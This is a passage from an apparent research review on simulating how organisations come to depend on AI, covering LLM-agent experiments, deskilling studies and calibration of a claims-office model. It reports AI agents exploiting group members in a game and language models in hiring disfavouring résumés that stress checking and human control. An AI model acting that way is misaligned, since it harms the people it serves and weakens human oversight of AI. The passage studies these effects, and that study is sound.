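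The agents' instructions gave the payoffs and used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. Exploited members always noticed and had to leave, though they might later get the chance to return. With the parameter values in these runs ($\kappa$ = 1, $\ell$ = 0.6, $d$ = 0.4, $\delta$ = 0.99), groups of three to seven are both worth joining and small enough for the threat of exit to work.

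The agents never settled permanently into such groups. They joined larger groups because shares were cheaper there, and one group reached fourteen members. Leaders exploited their members, the members left, and new groups formed. At least two groups of three to seven members existed at the same time in 117 of the 200 epochs, but agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of that size.

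| | One leader at the start | No leader at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with at least two groups of 3–7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Exploitation of ordinary members, after the first epoch | 52.9% of the time | 42.2% of the time |
| Leaders' share of the total gain from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100 per cent means that the other members did worse than they would have done alone. The differences between the columns are based on five pairs of runs, so they are only suggestive. The evidence for a high level of exploitation in both columns is much stronger, and the replacement of lost members probably explains it. If a leader can replace a lost member after one epoch, the largest accountable group in this game has two members, which is too small to be worth joining.

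The researchers also gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, every leadership and exploitation decision that Luna had faced. Luna volunteered to lead in 97 per cent of cases and Sol in 99 per cent. But Sol began new exploitation in 42 per cent of 1,988 cases, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. In groups above the size limit, Sol did so in 44 per cent of cases and Luna in 28 per cent.

When only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's written explanations focused on the higher costs after members left, while Sol's focused on the newcomers who would replace them. Sol's expectation was closer to how the game worked. However, such explanations may not reveal what caused a choice. Sol also never faced the consequences of its choices, because it was responding to histories that Luna had produced, so thirty Sol agents playing one another might have behaved differently.

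### How far this carries over to people who rely on AI

The runs are direct evidence about AI agents that choose other AI agents to act for them, at least for these models and instructions, but they are weaker evidence about people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language-model agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects in comparable markets. People might also stay with an exploitative leader out of habit, or leave in anger even if leaving makes them worse off.

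The exit probability, $\alpha$, is the most useful part of the theory to borrow. It was 1 in the runs, but an organisation that depends on AI may rarely notice harm and be unable to leave when it does. If the claims office has an even chance of noticing harm and can then leave only one time in five, $\alpha$ is 0.1. With the other numbers from the worked example, the size limit falls from seven to three. A simulation of dependency should calculate $\alpha$ from the current levels of review and skill, so that $\alpha$ falls when they fall.

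The size limit itself carries over less well. It comes from sharing a fixed cost, whereas most AI suppliers earn a margin from each customer and lose that margin when the customer goes, whether they have ten customers or ten thousand. If the supplier loses $r$ per round, the condition for honesty becomes

$$\alpha\,\delta^L\,r \ge d\,(1-\delta^L),$$

and group size drops out. Long contracts and weak exit still encourage exploitation, but a large supplier is no more tempted than a small one.

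### A simulated board votes on handing over power

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated the decision to delegate to AI. They suspected that a language model used for hiring would favour applicants who trust AI, and that a board of such people would then give AI more power.

In the hiring half of the study, researchers had a language model rewrite the opening paragraph of each of 566 real résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, another stressed checking and human control, a third mentioned AI as an ordinary tool, and the last left AI out. The qualifications stayed the same. All seven models tested preferred each of the other versions to the one stressing checking and human control. Expressing trust did not consistently help, since two of the seven preferred the ordinary-tool version to the trusting one.

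For the other half, GPT-4o played boards whose members all held one of the four attitudes. The boards voted on 154 proposals. Some would transfer executive authority to autonomous AI agents, and the rest would make ordinary operational changes. About half of all the proposals contained one fatal flaw that a reader could find in the text, such as an arithmetical contradiction or a breach of regulations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the approval rates and gaps that Mao and colleagues report.

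| Board's attitude | Approved sound proposals | Approved flawed proposals to delegate to AI | Approved flawed ordinary proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 100% | 72% |
| Uses AI as an ordinary tool | 100% | 95% | 58% |
| Does not mention AI | 97.5% | 55% | 47% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 13% | 17% |

The most interesting result is in the second row, where instructions to treat AI as an ordinary tool raised approval of flawed delegation almost as much as instructions to trust it did. The sceptical boards' result is less surprising, because they were instructed to value verification.

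These figures rest on about nineteen flawed delegation proposals, each shown once as written by a person and once as written by AI. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model would probably spot more of the flaws. The biggest limitation is that Mao and colleagues tested two links of a feedback loop separately and did not run the full loop. They assigned the boards' attitudes themselves, and approving a proposal did not change who did the next round of hiring.

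### Keeping a simulated company coherent for a year

Running the loop would need agents that remember their plans and commitments for a long time. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated software company of fifteen agents, made up of a boss, managers and workers. Its program, TaskWeave, broke a yearly goal into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans, recorded finished work and passed earlier results to the agents that needed them. Another language model wrote a checklist for each plan and used the work summaries to judge how much the company had completed.

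With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the company completed 82 per cent of its monthly checkpoints on time and 93 per cent eventually. With GLM-4-Flash, it eventually completed 68 per cent of its weekly checkpoints, but its monthly plans were too unclear to score. With Llama 3.1, it failed at both the weekly and monthly levels. These are all old models, so current ones should do better.

A weak model can produce behaviour that looks like evidence of dependence. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated company, weaker models sent most of the work to a few roles and left others idle. An observer could mistake this for authority becoming concentrated, or mistake forgotten plans for managers losing control. Before studying either effect, a modeller should check that the simulated firm can keep to a plan when nothing in the simulation pushes it to deviate.

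The study tests coherence but not shifts of authority, because the researchers fixed in advance who could delegate to whom. A simulation of AI dependence would have to let agents change those delegation rules. It would also need to store each worker's skill outside the language model. Telling a model to play a claims adjuster who is out of practice doesn't remove its knowledge of claims, so the program should track the adjuster's skill with an equation and add more errors to her unaided work as that skill declines.

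### Results that change with the set-up

The rules of interaction can matter as much as the agents. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) put four buyers and four sellers in a market and varied only the trading rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a continuous auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept an existing offer or post their own. The table gives the percentage of the possible gains from trade that the agents achieved.

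| Rules of trade | Average of four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous auction | 71.5 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 56.4 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Gemini traded perfectly in the call market but badly in the continuous auction, so a researcher who used only one of them would misjudge how well it trades. Some of this variation is realistic, since market rules also change what people do. But laboratory markets with people usually favour the side that posts the prices, and the agents' markets favoured the other side. Buyers took 84 per cent of the gains when sellers posted the prices, and sellers took 86 per cent when buyers posted them.

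In the claims office, the modeller similarly has to choose whether adjusters see the AI system's draft before or after they form a view, and whether the head of claims speaks first in a meeting. The result may depend on the order chosen.

Changing the wording without changing the rules can have even larger effects. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They described the same payoff-maximising character either as a paragraph or as a bullet list. With GPT-5.2, the agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek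 V3.2. Changing how the program displayed past moves had little effect.

The form of a question also affects votes. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents who shared a fishery write and vote on their own laws. A law expelling a member passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named that member and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. A difference remained even when voters saw the full text of the law. In a simulated boardroom, a proposal to let AI take over "if the backlog exceeds a month" might similarly pass where a proposal for an immediate handover would fail.

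A model's answer can depend even on whether it is asked what it would do or what a participant would do. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that switching between these questions moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to generous choices, and that reversing the order of the options also shifted the results.

Interaction can compound such errors. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares language models with people in operations-management experiments and finds that experiments with several agents were less likely to replicate. In one of these, shoppers who know little about a product should learn from whether better-informed shoppers queue for it. When some models played the informed shoppers, their choices did not reveal what they knew about the product, so the other shoppers could not learn from them. A simulated adjuster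 who copies colleagues would have the same problem if those colleagues behaved unrealistically.

### Models that may know the expected answer

Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, so a model told that it works in an office gradually adopting AI might recognise the story and continue it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose latest version covers 576 simulation studies, estimates how common this problem is. The auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65 per cent of cases. Earlier models scored 51 per cent on a smaller sample, so the problem may grow as models improve.

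The same six models judged that about half of the instructions steered agents towards the result, but this figure is rougher because their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human experts. The auditors' reproductions give better evidence. One earlier study reported that agents came to believe fake news through confirmation bias, but its instructions told them to show that bias. When the auditors removed that line, the share who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. In another study, agents seemed to follow the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The share of balanced relationships fell from 61 to 34 per cent when the purpose was less obvious and agents had to work out from conversation who liked whom. But a few very popular agents still emerged in a simulated friendship network after the auditors redesigned it.

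For AI dependence, the equivalent mistake would be to tell simulated adjusters that they are busy and tend to trust the software, then report that they stopped checking.

*Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets, tested for leakage by showing each model the instructions and asking which experiment they came from and what that experiment found. The researchers also searched the agents' explanations for giveaway words, and found the name of an economist known for such experiments in those written by OpenAI's o3. A modeller of the claims office could ask the same questions and rewrite the scenario if a model identifies it as a test of automation complacency.

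Recognition does not shift results in a predictable direction. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), some classic psychological effects appeared only when the instructions named the experiment, and another never appeared. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that models could state how people would behave and still fail to behave that way in the simulation. Adding background information or more agents did not help, but changing the model or the wording made a large difference. A modeller therefore cannot correct for leakage by subtracting a known bias.

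### The defenders' replies and the checks they propose

Defenders of the method concede most of these faults. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) replies that theoretical arguments about what language models lack can settle only so much, and that researchers should test the simulations against evidence. Chupilkin points out that simulations make it easy to change one rule while holding everything else fixed, which is hard to do in a real institution. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) credits language-model agents with handling vague instructions and avoiding some of the costs of experiments on people, but warns that the agents vary too little. This is a serious weakness in models of adoption, because differences in skill between people help determine whether a population gets stuck.

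Another reply is that every method is sensitive to something. Survey results depend on wording, and agent-based models depend on their starting values. Ye and colleagues agree, but answer that other fields have routines for handling their sensitivities and this one needs its own. They propose that researchers state a claim, vary the set-up and then place the claim in one of four categories. For the claim that managers cut review after quiet weeks, the outcomes might be as follows.

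| Verdict | What the runs would show |
|---|---|
| Robust | Managers cut review under every reasonable set-up tested |
| Scope-limited | They do so only when errors are rare, which is a real condition in offices |
| Implementation-sensitive | They do so only when their character description is a bullet list |
| Inconclusive | The runs vary too much to tell |

The checks can take a lot of computation. Three formats, three wordings and four models make 36 set-ups, or 1,080 runs with thirty repeats of each. If sixty adjusters each made one decision a week for a year, those runs would include nearly 3.4 million decisions. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim and checking less in a study that only looks for ideas, while a policy recommendation would need the strictest audit.

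Modellers can also replace the language model with a written rule in an otherwise identical simulation, which takes little extra work. If the office gets stuck either way, the feedback between review and recorded errors is probably responsible. If it gets stuck only with the language model, the modeller has to look for the cause in the model or its instructions. A result that passes all these checks is stable, but it still has to be compared with what real offices do.

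### Exercises played by people

Human players avoid some of these problems and can explain their choices afterwards. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, teams act as governments and AI companies. On each turn they choose policies, decide what research to pursue and negotiate with one another, partly in secret. Facilitators then decide what happens and describe the new situation.

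*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and describes races that destabilised the simulated world, and international agreements that players repeatedly reached but found hard to keep. The game concerns the race to build AI more than the gradual transfer of office work, so it bears on delegation only indirectly, by showing that players can see that a race is dangerous and still find it hard to stop.

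RAND's AI crisis games begin later, when something has already gone wrong. They use the "Day After" format, which RAND developed in the 1990s. Players first respond to a future crisis, then return to the present and discuss what they would have wanted in place beforehand. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, published in 2025, players act as senior American officials during a large cyberattack involving AI agents. The right response depends on who or what is behind the attack, and the players cannot be sure. This matters for anyone handing over decisions, because formal authority to act is of limited use to people who do not know what is controlling the system or how to isolate it.

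An insurer could run a smaller exercise on the same pattern. In the morning, managers would decide how much work to hand to the AI system over three simulated years, and at noon the facilitator would announce that the system had failed. The discussion afterwards might reveal why managers had ignored an early warning.

Such exercises cannot show how often organisations lose control. The sessions are not a random sample, because the players chose to attend a workshop on AI risk and the facilitator decided when the system failed and how badly. Even if they were, and players handed over too much in six sessions out of eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 35 to 97 per cent. More sessions would narrow the interval but would not correct for the choice of players or the facilitator's decisions.

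Having language models play thousands of sessions would avoid the problem of small numbers and give a precise frequency for the models, but that frequency could be wrong for people. Max Lamparth and colleagues tested this substitution in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models, and found that the simulated teams could be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario affected them significantly.

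## Setting the numbers from evidence

The modeller has to decide how fast skill fades and how many AI errors reviewers catch, whether equations, language models or people play the adjusters. Most of the values so far were invented. Calibration replaces them with estimates from observation, and studies now provide estimates for a few of them.

### How fast skill fades

The best-known field study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced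 with those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

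A rough calculation turns this into an erosion rate. Suppose that AI caused the whole fall, and that detection relative to its old level measures skill. About half of the later colonoscopies used AI. If skill grows and fades at the same rate $\varepsilon$, as in the model by Frigerio and colleagues, a fully skilled doctor who uses AI half the time has skill

$$s(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,e^{-\varepsilon t}$$

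after $t$ days. Detection fell to 79 per cent of its old level after about two months' exposure on average, so someone who always used AI would lose half their skill in about 76 days. The ends of the confidence interval give 31 days and nearly a year.

Even that range assumes that nothing else lowered detection, which is doubtful. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the fall, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

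Even with AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found without AI before it was introduced. They may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for. Or the patients or the workload may have changed in a way that lowered detection with and without AI, in which case part of the fall was not caused by lost skill.

Doctors may also have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, as van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested in a letter about the study. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to this and other letters.

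A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
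|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a loss close to the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

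Timing may explain the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after the AI is gone. A modeller could therefore represent each worker's attention, which drops and recovers quickly, separately from their skill, which changes slowly. Otherwise the model would count a lapse of attention as a loss of skill.

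The evidence is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. By contrast, a small retrospective study of six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reported better quality measures in the independent work of those who had trained with AI.

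Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and workloads, but they measure something slightly different. Frigerio and colleagues describe experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they had it, but could reduce their unaided performance afterwards. In other experiments, people learned more from explanations that left the decision to them than from recommendations, although recommendations did improve the immediate decision.

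These results don't measure how fast an expert forgets. Someone who does badly after a session with AI may have learned less during it, or may be making less effort. The programming trial mentioned earlier doesn't measure forgetting either, because the developers in it were learning a new library. A model should use such results to reduce how much people learn from a task done with AI, without changing the decay rate.

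No single erosion rate from medicine is very reliable for a claims office, so the modeller should run the simulation with no lasting erosion, with a half-life of a year and with a half-life of a month.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Controlled experiments have tested over-reliance on AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the first of their three main experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

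People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Those with access to it were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although half of its answers were wrong.

It is tempting to enter 80 per cent in a model as the share of errors that AI causes, but many of these people would have been wrong anyway. Those working alone solved only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Among people with access to the chatbot, accuracy was 31.5 per cent on the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, a fall of 14.3 points. They consulted it on 52.8 per cent of those puzzles, so if the rest of their answers were as good as those of people working alone, each hundred consultations caused

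$$\frac{14.3}{0.528} \approx 27$$

extra errors. By this estimate, about 46 of every hundred people would have been right alone, and the wrong answer misled 27 of them. The same reasoning predicts 92 per cent accuracy after a right answer, which is close to the observed rate of following.

A simulation needs both figures. The share of AI errors that people catch, about 20 per cent here, determines how many reach customers. The 27 extra errors measure the harm compared with having no AI.

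In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so a modeller can't tell how much each contributed. Few claims offices could give such immediate feedback, because it may take months to discover a wrong decision.

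A 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy but hardly changed how often people followed the AI's wrong answers (72.3 per cent with the limit and 74.6 per cent without), which is a reason not to assume that busier adjusters will accept more bad drafts. People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, so the simulated adjusters should vary in how much they trust it.

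The puzzles are a poor match for claims work. Participants had no professional training in them, nobody suffered from a mistake, and the chatbot was wrong half the time. An adjuster has years of experience but may see only one wrong draft in a hundred, which makes it harder to stay alert. Still, 20 to 42 per cent is a reasonable starting range for the share of errors caught, and the office can replace it with its own figure by planting wrong drafts and counting how many adjusters catch.

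### How much judgement people hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, over one week in December 2025. A language model rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the AI, or let it decide or script a personal action.

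Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

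These are rates of potential harm per conversation, and it is hard to tell from them how many people are affected. If the severe cases involving actions were spread evenly across users, someone who had five conversations a day would have such a case about every three years. But if a few heavy users accounted for most of them, nearly everyone else would have none.

Sharma and colleagues also studied user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose, particularly after May 2025. The mix of people who chose to send ratings may have changed over that year, so the rise is not a reliable growth rate for delegation in a model.

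Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is some evidence for a reinforcing loop, in which developers train models on users' approval and the models then encourage more deference, but the study did not test the whole loop.

For the claims office, the rating scheme is more useful than the rates. When the AI risked distorting someone's beliefs, the subject was most often what another person was thinking or feeling. Adjusters face the same question when they suspect a claimant of lying. The office could rate its adjusters' conversations with the AI system on the same four-level scale, from none to severe, but it should check the ratings by hand. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

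### What organisations report

Organisations usually publish totals, which are hard to match to a model's variables. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. "Steer or contribute" could mean choosing the design, rewriting half the code or typing one correction. These imply very different amounts of real authority, so the other 12 per cent may not measure how much the company has handed over completely.

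In this figure, a typo in a comment also counts as much as a change to a security system. An insurer that copied the figure into a simulation would assume that claims resemble code and that its managers resemble engineers at a company that builds AI. A modeller would do better to use the figure to check a finished model of a software firm, after defining which simulated actions count as steering.

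### Calibrating the claims office

An office can get better numbers by measuring itself. In an appendix to their paper, Huang and Vishnoi describe how to estimate the parameters of their single-user model from repeated tasks. The procedure divides time into windows, such as quarters, and needs three measurements in each:

- the share of tasks people delegated
- the average loss on tasks they did without AI
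- the average loss of the AI on comparable tasks when nobody corrected it

The second measurement is the difficult one, because adjusters who choose which claims to settle by hand may keep the easy ones and look more skilled than they are. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend probe tasks, which are randomly chosen tasks that people have to do without AI.

Suppose the office counts a wrong decision as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. In the model, average loss is $(1-\theta)^2$, where $\theta$ is skill, so skill is one minus the square root of the error rate. In one quarter, the adjusters delegate 40 per cent of claims and get 16 per cent of the probes wrong, so their skill is 0.6. The AI system gets 4 per cent wrong, so its skill is 0.8. In the next quarter, the adjusters delegate 46 per cent of claims and get 17.6 per cent of the probes wrong, so their skill has fallen to 0.58.

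According to the model, practice should have raised their skill by

$$\theta(1-\theta)^2(1-p) = 0.6 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 0.058 .$$

Disuse should have lowered it by

$$\Delta\,p\,\theta^2(1-\theta) = \Delta \times 0.4 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.058\,\Delta .$$

Skill actually fell by 0.02, so the decay rate $\Delta$ is about 1.35. Delegation rose by 0.06. In the model, this rise equals $\kappa \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times (0.16 - 0.04)$, so the adjustment speed $\kappa$ is about 2.1. With more quarters, the office would fit the values to all the changes by least squares.

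These estimates put the saddle at a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of 16 per cent. The adjusters have less skill and delegate more than this, so the model predicts they will eventually delegate everything.

If 25 adjusters each do one probe a week, the office has 325 probes a quarter, which is too few for a precise estimate. The change in skill between two quarters then has a standard error of about 0.036, nearly twice the change the office is trying to measure, and the 95 per cent interval for $\Delta$ runs from about 0.1 to 2.6. Four probes a week each would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 2.0. But at the old pace of twenty claims a week, they would take a fifth of everyone's time. They would also give the adjusters practice, which would slow the erosion being measured.

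Huang and Vishnoi show the arithmetic with made-up data from four windows of fifty tasks, which give a decay rate of 2.38 and an adjustment speed of 4.59. With real right-or-wrong decisions, samples of that size would be far too small.

The procedure also assumes that practice raises skill at a known speed, and more probes won't correct the error if that assumption is wrong. If the adjusters' skill had stayed at exactly 0.6 because nobody gets better than that at this job, the formula would still give $\Delta$ = 1, since it treats the missing improvement as decay. The office can avoid this by randomly assigning adjusters to do different shares of their work by hand, then estimating the speeds of learning and decay separately.

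For a simulation of the whole office, the modeller would need the following data.

| Number to set | Data the office needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A log of who decided each claim and what they changed | Signed but unread drafts look like human decisions |
| Unaided skill | Random probes, marked by two senior adjusters who have not seen the AI's answer | The markers may also be out of practice |
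| AI skill | The AI's uncorrected answers to the same probes, every quarter | An update halfway through a quarter mixes two systems |
| Errors caught | Planted wrong drafts | Adjusters learn to recognise them |
| Learning and decay | Random assignment to different amounts of manual work | Adjusters swap cases informally |
| Action without approval | Permission settings and a log of what the AI did under them | The settings may be the supplier's defaults and not anyone's choice |
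| Managers' reactions | Dated changes to review, with the errors and costs known at the time | A few changes a year are too few to fit a rule |

The last row is the weakest. The earlier rule that managers raise review by a tenth after a week with errors would take many years to check in one office. A group of insurers could pool their records if they defined errors and review the same way.

### Short studies, individuals and changing AI

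Simulations often run for a decade, but the longest of these studies followed doctors for a couple of years and the shortest lasted for seven puzzles. Extending their results requires an assumption about what happens next. Suppose AI did cause the Polish doctors' unaided detection to fall to 79 per cent of its old level. The three months of data fit both a loss of skill and a lapse in attention. If the doctors were losing skill according to the formula above, detection would be close to 50 per cent of its old level after two years. If they were only paying less attention, it might stay at 79 per cent and recover soon after the AI was removed.

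Results about individuals may not hold for organisations. If one reviewer catches 20 per cent of wrong drafts, two would catch 36 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still only 20 per cent if they miss the same errors. An organisation can also lose ability even when no individual does, if it doesn't replace experts who retire. To set these numbers, the modeller needs staff records and tests that send planted errors through the whole review process.

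The AI keeps changing. The Polish results come from a system installed in 2021, and Shaw and Nave used a chatbot from 2024. Pedersen and colleagues used one version of their software throughout, which makes the phases comparable, but the trial ended in June 2025 with a tool chosen years earlier. Huang and Vishnoi's procedure averages the AI's losses over all windows, but an office whose system improves should calculate the AI's skill separately for each quarter and run an old version on the same probes as the new one. It can then tell whether the AI got better or the claims got easier.

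### Two explanations for one adoption curve

Even perfect records of AI use may not show why delegation increased. Suppose delegation at the office rises from 30 to 70 per cent over five quarters. The adjusters may be losing skill and so need the AI system more, or their skill may be unchanged while the system improves. Both explanations can produce exactly the same curve in Huang and Vishnoi's model, because delegation there responds only to the gap between the human and AI error rates. The table uses an adjustment speed of 5.

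| Quarter | Claims delegated | If skill is fading: adjusters' errors, AI's errors | If AI is improving: adjusters' errors, AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20%, 16% | 20%, 16% |
| 2 | 34% | 23%, 16% | 20%, 13% |
| 3 | 42% | 26%, 16% | 20%, 10% |
| 4 | 54% | 29%, 16% | 20%, 7% |
| 5 | 70% | 32%, 16% | 20%, 4% |

If the office switched the AI system off in the fifth quarter, errors on the delegated claims would rise by 16 percentage points in both cases, so the size of the jump alone would not settle the matter. The error rate would reach 32 per cent in one case, much worse than the adjusters' 20 per cent before the AI arrived, and would only return to 20 per cent in the other.

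The right remedy also depends on which explanation is correct. Regular practice without AI should slow the rise in delegation if the adjusters' skill is fading, but it would change little if the AI is improving, because the adjusters would have no lost skill to recover.

Quarterly probes and AI benchmarks would distinguish skill loss from improvement in the AI, and would show how much each contributed if both occurred. For example, if adjusters' error rate rose from 20 to 24 per cent while the AI's fell from 16 to 8, the gap would grow by 12 percentage points, 4 from skill loss and 8 from improvement in the AI. An experiment would provide stronger evidence. The office could randomly choose some teams to get extra practice and others to stay on the old version of the AI system, then compare how much each team delegates a year later. It would also have to record instructions from management,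 since an order to use the system more could produce the same delegation curve even if neither error rate changed.

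## Testing whether the model's conclusions hold

Even with well-measured numbers, a simulation can be wrong because of a programming mistake, a lucky choice of values or a rule that guarantees the result. Modellers usually start with the tests that take the least work. They check that the program does what its description says, then vary the numbers one at a time and together, and then change the model's structure. After that, they compare the results with data they have not used and look for conditions under which the conclusion fails.

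### Checking the code and its description

Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that modellers can check code with high confidence, but that it is harder to check whether the equations describe the world. Most code checks use cases with known answers. In the claims office, the number of claims that arrive each week must equal the number settled plus the change in the backlog. In Lambiotte's population model, the thresholds for adopting AI and for giving it up should coincide if skill never fades, so a lasting gap between them in that case would point to a bug.

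Another check is to shorten the time step. If skill fades continuously at a rate of 0.8, a worker should have 20 per cent of it left after two time units. A program that updates skill once per unit leaves 4 per cent, and one that updates it ten times per unit leaves 19 per cent. A modeller who used the first program could report a collapse in skill that came from the step size.

A second programmer should also be able to rebuild the model from its description. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) updates a standard format that ecologists introduced in 2006 for writing these descriptions. ODD stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details.

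| Element | What it might contain for the claims office |
|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | The question is whether review can collapse. The model should reproduce the drop in edited drafts in the second year |
| Entities, state variables and scales | Adjusters with skill and trust, claims with a value, an office with a backlog. Weekly steps for ten years |
| Process overview and scheduling | Claims arrive, the AI system decides, adjusters review, managers change the review rate, skills change |
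| Design concepts | The managers' rule is written in. Any collapse of review emerges from it |
| Initialisation | Sixty adjusters, with skills drawn from test results |
| Input data | Weekly claim numbers from the office's records |
| Submodels | Every equation, with the origin of each number |

The fourth element covers eleven concepts. Grimm and colleagues consider the most important to be the distinction between processes the modeller imposes and those that arise from the agents' own adaptive decisions. They also find that modellers tend to describe the model they have in mind, and offer the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." A full description usually takes five to ten pages, so it often goes in a supplement, which reviewers read less carefully.

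### Varying the numbers

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when the inputs change. Take the single-user model with delegation fixed at a share $p$, a decay rate $\Delta$ and a ceiling $c$ on what practice can achieve. Skill settles at

$$\theta^\infty = \frac{c\,(1-p)}{1-p+\Delta p}.$$

With $p$ = 0.3, $\Delta$ = 1.35 and $c$ = 1, skill is 0.63. Suppose the modeller claims that adjusters will keep a skill of at least 0.5. Raising delegation to 0.4 lowers skill to 0.53, raising the decay rate to 2 lowers it to 0.54, and lowering the ceiling to 0.8 lowers it to 0.51. The claim holds under each change alone, but the first two together lower skill to 0.43, and all three lower it to 0.34. A modeller who varied only one number at a time would have missed this.

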